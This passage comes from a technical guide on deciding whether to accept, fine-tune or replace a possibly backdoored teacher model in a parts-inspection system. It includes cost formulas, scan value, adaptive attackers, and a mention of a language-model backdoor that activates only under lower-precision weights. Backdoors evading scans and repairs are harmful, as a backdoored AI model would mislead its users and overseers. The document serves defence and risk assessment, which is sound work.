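A surviving backdoor therefore costs $1 million on average, which is 20% of $5 million. The three expected costs in dollars are

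$$\begin{aligned}C_{\text{accept}}&=500{,}000\,p\\ C_{\text{fine-tune}}&=1{,}000+20{,}000\,(0.13+0.88p)+150{,}000\,p=3{,}600+167{,}600\,p\\ C_{\text{replace}}&=40{,}000+0.001\times 500{,}000=40{,}500.\end{aligned}$$

Accepting the risk costs nothing when *p* is zero, but the cost rises quickly with *p*. Fine-tuning has a small fixed cost, and its cost rises a third as fast. The cost of replacement does not depend on the old teacher.

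The thresholds are the values of *p* at which two options cost the same. Accepting and fine-tuning are equal when 500,000*p* = 3,600 + 167,600*p*, so

$$p=\frac{3{,}600}{332{,}400}\approx 1.1\%.$$

Fine-tuning and replacement are equal when 3,600 + 167,600*p* = 40,500, so

$$p=\frac{36{,}900}{167{,}600}\approx 22\%.$$

The manufacturer should accept the risk below 1.1%, fine-tune between 1.1% and 22%, and replace the teacher above 22%. The table shows the results of applying the formulas to the central estimates for the three candidate teachers and to the 5% example used for scanning, rounded to the nearest $100.

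| Prior *p* | Accept | Fine-tune | Replace | Cheapest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16% (signed release) | $800 | $3,900 | $40,500 | Accept |
| 0.9% (community fine-tune) | $4,500 | $5,100 | $40,500 | Accept |
| 2.5% (merge) | $12,500 | $7,800 | $40,500 | Fine-tune |
| 5% (worked example) | $25,000 | $12,000 | $40,500 | Fine-tune |

If the loss were $50 million, because a faulty part could injure people, the thresholds would fall to about 0.1% and 2.7%. The manufacturer would then fine-tune even the signed release, and would replace a teacher whose *p* is 5%. The first threshold falls about tenfold because the benefit of fine-tuning grows tenfold while its fixed cost stays the same.

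### What a scan is worth

A scan removes no backdoor. It has value only because the manufacturer can choose a different action after an alarm than after a pass. If *p*₊ and *p*₋ are the updated probabilities after an alarm and after no alarm, the value of the scan is

$$V=\min_a C_a(p)-\Big[\Pr(\text{alarm})\min_a C_a(p_+)+\Pr(\text{no alarm})\min_a C_a(p_-)\Big],$$

where *a* runs over the available actions. The first term is the cost of the best action without a scan, and the bracket is the average cost of the best action with one.

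With *p* at 5%, the manufacturer would fine-tune without a scan, at an expected cost of $11,980. A scan with a sensitivity of 88% and a false-alarm rate of 5% raises an alarm 9.15% of the time. After an alarm, the chance of a backdoor is 48%, and the manufacturer replaces the teacher for $40,500. Without an alarm, the chance is 0.66%, and the manufacturer accepts the risk at an expected cost of about $3,300. The expected cost with a scan is 0.0915 × 40,500 + 0.9085 × 3,300, or about $6,700, so the scan is worth about $5,300.

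With a false-alarm rate of 20%, an alarm raises *p* only to 19%, and the manufacturer fine-tunes as it would have done without the scan. The scan helps only by letting the manufacturer skip fine-tuning after a pass, and its value drops to about $800, which could be less than the cost of a day of an engineer's time.

| Prior *p* | Action without a scan | Value if *f* = 5% | Value if *f* = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
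| 0.16% | Accept | $300 | $0 |
| 0.9% | Accept | $2,400 | $1,900 |
| 2.5% | Fine-tune | $3,400 | $1,800 |
| 5% | Fine-tune | $5,300 | $800 |

The zero in the first row is there because an alarm would raise *p* from 0.16% to only 0.7%, still below the 1.1% threshold. The manufacturer would accept the risk whatever the result, so it has no reason to run the scan. A scan can also be pointless when the teacher is suspicious. If *p* is 10% and the false-alarm rate is 20%, a pass lowers *p* only to 1.6%, which is still above the threshold, so the manufacturer will fine-tune. It will also fine-tune after an alarm if the budget rules out replacing the teacher.

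At a *p* of 5%, a perfect scan would let the manufacturer replace the teacher only in the 5% of cases that need it, at an average cost of about $2,000. Any scan of this teacher is therefore worth at most about $10,000 to the manufacturer.

These values assume that the attacker did not design the backdoor to evade the scan. If half of the likely attackers design theirs to evade it, and sensitivity falls to 46.5% as in the earlier example, the better scan is worth about $1,300 instead of $5,300. If a replacement bought after an alarm is related to the flagged teacher, its own *p* will be well above 0.1%.

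### The weakest input

The manufacturer can measure how much accuracy is lost in fine-tuning, but it has little basis for the 0.15, which assumes that fine-tuning removes 70% of the backdoors that would otherwise survive. If fine-tuning does not lower *t* at all, its expected cost becomes 3,600 + 517,600*p*, which for every value of *p* is higher than the cost of accepting the risk. The manufacturer should then accept the risk if *p* is below 8.1% and replace the teacher if it is above.

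In tests by Xu and colleagues, fine-tuning and two similar repairs removed BadNets in all 33 cases under the benchmark's standard settings, but in only 15 of 33 when the backdoored models had been trained without lowering the learning rate. The repairs removed four other backdoors in only 1 of 69 cases. If the five backdoors were equally likely, and fine-tuning always removed BadNets but none of the others, it would lower *t* from 0.5 to 0.4. The manufacturer should then fine-tune only when *p* is between about 4.4% and 8.8%. At 5%, fine-tuning would save only $500.

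For a given *p*, the manufacturer can work out how effective fine-tuning must be. It is cheaper than accepting the risk if the value of *t* after fine-tuning satisfies

$$t_{\text{after}}<0.5-0.0176-\frac{0.0036}{p}.$$

This gives limits of 0.41 for a *p* of 5%, 0.34 for 2.5% and 0.08 for 0.9%. The manufacturer can compare these limits with the results of planting its own backdoors in copies of the model. If fine-tuning fails on most of them, a stronger repair may be worth the greater loss of accuracy. But I-BAU, one such repair, would cost about $114,000 a year if it lowered a clean model's accuracy by the published 5.70 points, so the manufacturer would do better to replace the teacher.

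### Further rows for the table

To evaluate a vote among three students, the manufacturer replaces *pt* with the chance that at least two students carry a working backdoor. It calculates this chance as before, using *pt* as the chance for each student. Suppose the vote costs $50,000, which covers finding and distilling two more teachers and buying a faster computer. Suppose also that, if the teachers are related, 60% of each student's risk again comes from a shared ancestor.

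The table's entry for training from scratch assumes $5,000 of extra work and a loss of three points of accuracy. It leaves out the risk that somebody poisoned the photographs.

Adversarial training addresses a separate danger, so its row shows what it adds to the cost of any other option. If a backdoor let through 5,000 bad parts, the $5 million loss would equal $1,000 a part. The manufacturer in the earlier example expected four attempts a year to pass a marked part, so lowering the success rate of those attempts by 35 points prevents 1.4 errors a year and saves $1,400. If adversarial training costs $2,000 in computation and staff time and lowers accuracy by one point, which loses another $20,000, its net cost is $20,600.

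| Option, with *p* = 5% | $5 million loss | $50 million loss |
|---|---|---|
| Accept | $25,000 | $250,000 |
| Fine-tune | $12,000 | $79,500 |
| Replace | $40,500 | $45,000 |
| Vote, teachers with separate histories | $51,800 | $68,400 |
| Vote, teachers with a shared ancestor | $65,300 | $203,000 |
| Train afresh | $65,000 | $65,000 |
| Adversarial training, added to any row | +$20,600 | +$8,000 |

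At this *p*, the vote costs more than replacement and leaves more risk, so the manufacturer can drop it. If the loss were $50 million and no teacher with a *p* of 0.1% were available, the vote would be cheaper than fine-tuning once *p* exceeded about 3.7%, provided that the teachers were unrelated.

The adversarial training row depends heavily on the cost of one bad part. The defence breaks even at about $15,700 a part. If the 100 marked parts that a determined subcontractor gets through caused the whole $5 million loss, each would cost $50,000, and the defence would save $70,000 a year for $22,000. That would reverse the earlier advice to leave it out. But the saving assumes that training against faint changes also works against a sticker or a dab of paint, and there is little evidence that it does. Controlling who can touch the parts would still be the better first step.

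### If *p* is only a guess

*p* is a judgement, but it doesn't need to be precise, because the manufacturer needs to know only whether it is above or below the 1.1% threshold. The range for the signed release (0.03% to 0.8%) is entirely below the threshold, so more research into the release's history would not change the choice. The ranges for the community fine-tune (0.2% to 4%) and the merge (0.6% to 11%) cross the threshold, so better information about those two models could be worth paying for.

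When the formula needs a single value from a range, the geometric mean used so far is slightly too low. Expected cost rises in proportion to *p*, so the right value is the average of all the values that the manufacturer considers possible, weighted by how plausible they are. If it considers *p* equally likely to fall within any given factor, such as 0.5% to 1% or 1% to 2%, the average over a range from *a* to *b* is

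$$\bar p=\frac{b-a}{\ln(b/a)}.$$

For the community fine-tune, this gives 1.27% instead of 0.9%, which crosses the threshold from accepting to fine-tuning. The mistake would have been cheap, because the two options differ by only about $600 at either value. An error in *p* matters most when it moves the estimate far past a threshold.

The manufacturer could also choose without settling on a single value for *p*. A worst-case rule picks the option whose highest possible cost is lowest. An option's regret is how much more it costs than the option that would have been best, and a minimax-regret rule picks the option whose largest possible regret is smallest. Each option's highest cost and largest regret occur at an end of the range for *p*, because every cost is a straight line in *p*. The results for the merge are as follows.

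| Option | Cost at *p* = 0.6% | Cost at *p* = 11% | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept | $3,000 | $55,000 | $33,000 |
| Fine-tune | $4,600 | $22,000 | $1,600 |
| Replace | $40,500 | $40,500 | $37,500 |

Fine-tuning is the best option under the expected-cost, worst-case and regret rules. If it might fail to lower *t* at all, its highest cost rises to $60,500, and replacement becomes the best option under the worst-case rule. Fine-tuning remains the best option under the regret rule because its largest regret, though it rises to $20,000, is still the smallest among the three options.

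Neither rule works well unless the manufacturer gives a range for *p*. If every value from 0 to 100% is allowed, both rules lead to spending $40,000 on replacement, even when the teacher is already a signed release from a trusted laboratory. These two rules are most useful as a check. If all three rules agree across a plausible range, the manufacturer can stop refining *p*, and if they disagree, it knows which input to investigate.

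### If attackers respond to defences

The formula uses fixed values for *t* and *u*, but an attacker who learns which defence the manufacturer uses can prepare for it. The manufacturer can allow for this by averaging over prepared and unprepared attackers, as it did when estimating *t* for distillation. If half of the attackers design backdoors that fine-tuning cannot remove, *t* after fine-tuning is 0.5 × 0.15 + 0.5 × 0.5, or 0.325. This raises the threshold for fine-tuning from 1.1% to 2.3%.

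Defences also change how hard attackers try. Ebel and Mitra (2022), in *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity*, model an attacker who would gain *G* from a success and pays *c* for each attempt. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability *s*, the attacker chooses the number of attempts *y* that maximises

$$G\big[1-(1-s)^y\big]-c\,y.$$

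The attacker makes no attempts when *s* is at or below 1 − *e*^(−*c*/*G*), which is about 9.5% for an attacker who would gain ten times the cost of an attempt. Above that level, a better defence can lead to more attempts. This attacker makes about 2.8 attempts when *s* is 50% and 3.7 when it is 24%. Cutting *s* from 50% to 24% therefore lowers the chance of at least one success only from 86% to 63%, while a further cut to 9.5% lowers it to zero.

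A fixed *u* can therefore overstate the effect of a moderate defence and understate the effect of one strong enough to make an attack unprofitable. The model suits adversarial stickers better than backdoors, because attempts with the same backdoor are not independent. If a repair has removed the backdoor, every attempt fails. The model also assumes that the attacker knows *s*, but a stranger who planted a backdoor years earlier may not know what the manufacturer has done since.

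### If the loss is rare but ruinous

The expected cost of $25,000 is an average of two very different outcomes. At a *p* of 5%, a manufacturer that accepts the risk has a 99.5% chance of losing nothing and a 0.5% chance of losing $5 million. Fine-tuning lowers the chance of the $5 million loss to 0.15%, and replacement lowers it to 0.01%. A company that could not survive that loss has good reason to pay more than the average to avoid it.

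The manufacturer can set a limit on the chance of a ruinous loss and choose the cheapest option that meets it. If the limit is 0.1% and *p* is 5%, fine-tuning doesn't meet it, so the manufacturer should replace the teacher, even though that costs $28,500 more on average. The limit is a judgement for the manufacturer's owners, and the calculation only gives its cost.

Another way is to price the loss by what it does to the company. Economists often assume that losing a given share of one's capital hurts equally at any level of wealth, which makes the value of capital logarithmic. For a company with capital *K*, a rare loss *L* then counts as much as a loss of

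$$K\ln\frac{K}{K-L}$$

would count for a company that cared only about averages. If *K* is $60 million and *L* is $50 million, this is about $107 million. The thresholds fall from 0.1% and 2.7% to about 0.05% and 1.5%.

*L* should also include harm to others if the manufacturer intends to take responsibility for it. A customer's injury may cost the manufacturer less than it costs the customer. *Investing in Cybersecurity* (2016) describes an extension of a standard spending model that adds such outside costs to the company's own, which raises the amount worth spending.

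### How much spending is too much?

Gordon and Loeb published that standard model in 2002. Its best-known rule is that a company should spend at most 1/*e*, or about 37%, of its expected loss on security. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (Callegaro, Fontana and colleagues, 2025) restates the original model's assumptions. An attack has a fixed probability and causes a fixed loss. Spending lowers the chance that the attack succeeds, and each extra dollar achieves less than the one before. The company minimises its average cost.

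One of the two families of curves that Gordon and Loeb studied shows where the 37% comes from. Let *E* be the expected loss before any spending, and suppose that spending *z* reduces it to *Ee*^(−*kz*), where *k* measures how effective the spending is. The total cost *Ee*^(−*kz*) + *z* is lowest at

$$z^*=\frac{\ln(kE)}{k},\qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{z^*}{E}=\frac{\ln(kE)}{kE}\le\frac{1}{e}.$$

The ratio is highest when *kE* equals *e*. If *kE* is below 1, the company should spend nothing. Ebel and Mitra report that other researchers proved the rule holds whenever the logarithm of the success probability is a convex function of spending.

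The rule fails for some other curves. Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, considers threats that enough money can remove completely. If a sum *b* removes the threat and smaller amounts leave a share (1 − *z*/*b*)^*r* of it, the best spending can reach a share

$$\left(\frac{r-1}{r}\right)^{r-1}$$

of the expected loss. This is 50% when *r* is 2 and approaches 100% as *r* approaches 1. Willemson also constructed a curve that meets all of the original conditions and still calls for spending close to 50%.

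Replacing the teacher is close to Willemson's case, because the manufacturer pays once and removes nearly all of the old teacher's risk. If fine-tuning did not work, replacement would become worthwhile at a *p* of 8.1%, where it costs $40,000 against an expected loss of $40,500. It would be the cheapest choice even at 99% of the expected loss, but a manager who treated the 37% rule as a ceiling would reject it.

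The rule is more useful as a check on smaller purchases. At a *p* of 5%, the untreated expected loss is $25,000, and 37% of that is $9,200. Fine-tuning costs about $4,500 including the lost accuracy, well within the limit. Spending $20,000 on several overlapping repairs would exceed it, so the manufacturer should ask for evidence that the later repairs remove something the first one misses.

When the attacker responds to the defences, Ebel and Mitra find that the best spending is generally well above the Gordon–Loeb figure and can jump sharply after a small change in the system's initial vulnerability. But more vulnerability does not always justify more spending. In the examples in *Coordination in Network Security Games* (2012), the best amount is zero when vulnerability is very low or very high, because affordable measures would then achieve too little.

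### What to record and when to decide again

The manufacturer should record its choice in enough detail for someone else to repeat the calculation. The record should identify the teacher by its digest and source, and list the options the manufacturer ruled out, with reasons. For every input, it should give the value, the range, the date and whether the figure is a measurement, a published result or a judgement. It should name the person who accepted the remaining risk, and state that risk as a probability and a sum of money.

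The record should include the scan's version and settings along with its result, since a later test may show that this version misses certain backdoors. The manufacturer should also keep the distillation photographs and a note of who supplied each batch. The photographs would be needed for poison forensics, a technique Vassilev and colleagues describe for tracing an attack discovered after deployment back to the training examples responsible.

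The most useful part of the record is how far each input can change before the choice does. The limits below apply if the manufacturer uses the merge with a *p* of 2.5% and fine-tunes it, with the other inputs held fixed.

| Input | Value used | Fine-tuning remains cheapest |
|---|---|---|
| Prior *p* | 2.5% | From 1.1% to 22% |
| *t* after fine-tuning | 0.15 | Below 0.34 |
| Chance of use | 20% | Above 9% |
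| Loss | $5 million | From $2.3 million to $55 million |
| Accuracy lost by a clean model | 0.13 points | Below 0.37 points |
| Value of one accuracy point | $20,000 | Below $51,000 |

The accuracy limit also determines how precise the manufacturer's measurement must be. To distinguish 0.13 points from 0.37, the manufacturer needs a margin of error of about 0.24 points. If the two versions of the model disagree on 2% of photographs, achieving that margin takes about 13,000 photographs, and inspectors would have to label about 270 of them.

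Several events should reopen the decision immediately:

- The laboratory or the uploader reports a break-in, or the uploader's account changes hands.
- Researchers publish a backdoor that survives the chosen repair, or show that the scan misses a common kind.
- A supplier who could gain from passing bad parts gets access to the photographs or to the parts before inspection.
- The manufacturer retrains the student, adds a new kind of part or starts using the model where a mistake could injure somebody.
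- Inspectors find an unexplained mark on parts that the model wrongly accepted.
- The legal classification of the system changes, or one of the dates for high-risk duties approaches.

The model should also be tested again after compression. Vassilev and colleagues cite an attack on language models in which the model behaves normally at full precision but is harmful when its weights are stored at lower precision. A student that passes its tests on a workstation may therefore need testing again in the form that will run beside the line.

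The manufacturer should respond quickly to a report of an attack elsewhere, even if it concerns a different model. Callegaro and colleagues note that cyberattacks often come in bursts, for example after somebody discovers a vulnerability. In their model, each attack temporarily raises the chance of another, and in their simulations a company that adjusted its spending as attacks arrived did significantly better than one that set it once. They studied attacks on computer systems in general, so the benefit may be a different size for backdoored models. If there is no reason to revisit the decision sooner, the manufacturer should repeat the calculation after a year, because the costs and the chance of use covered only that period.
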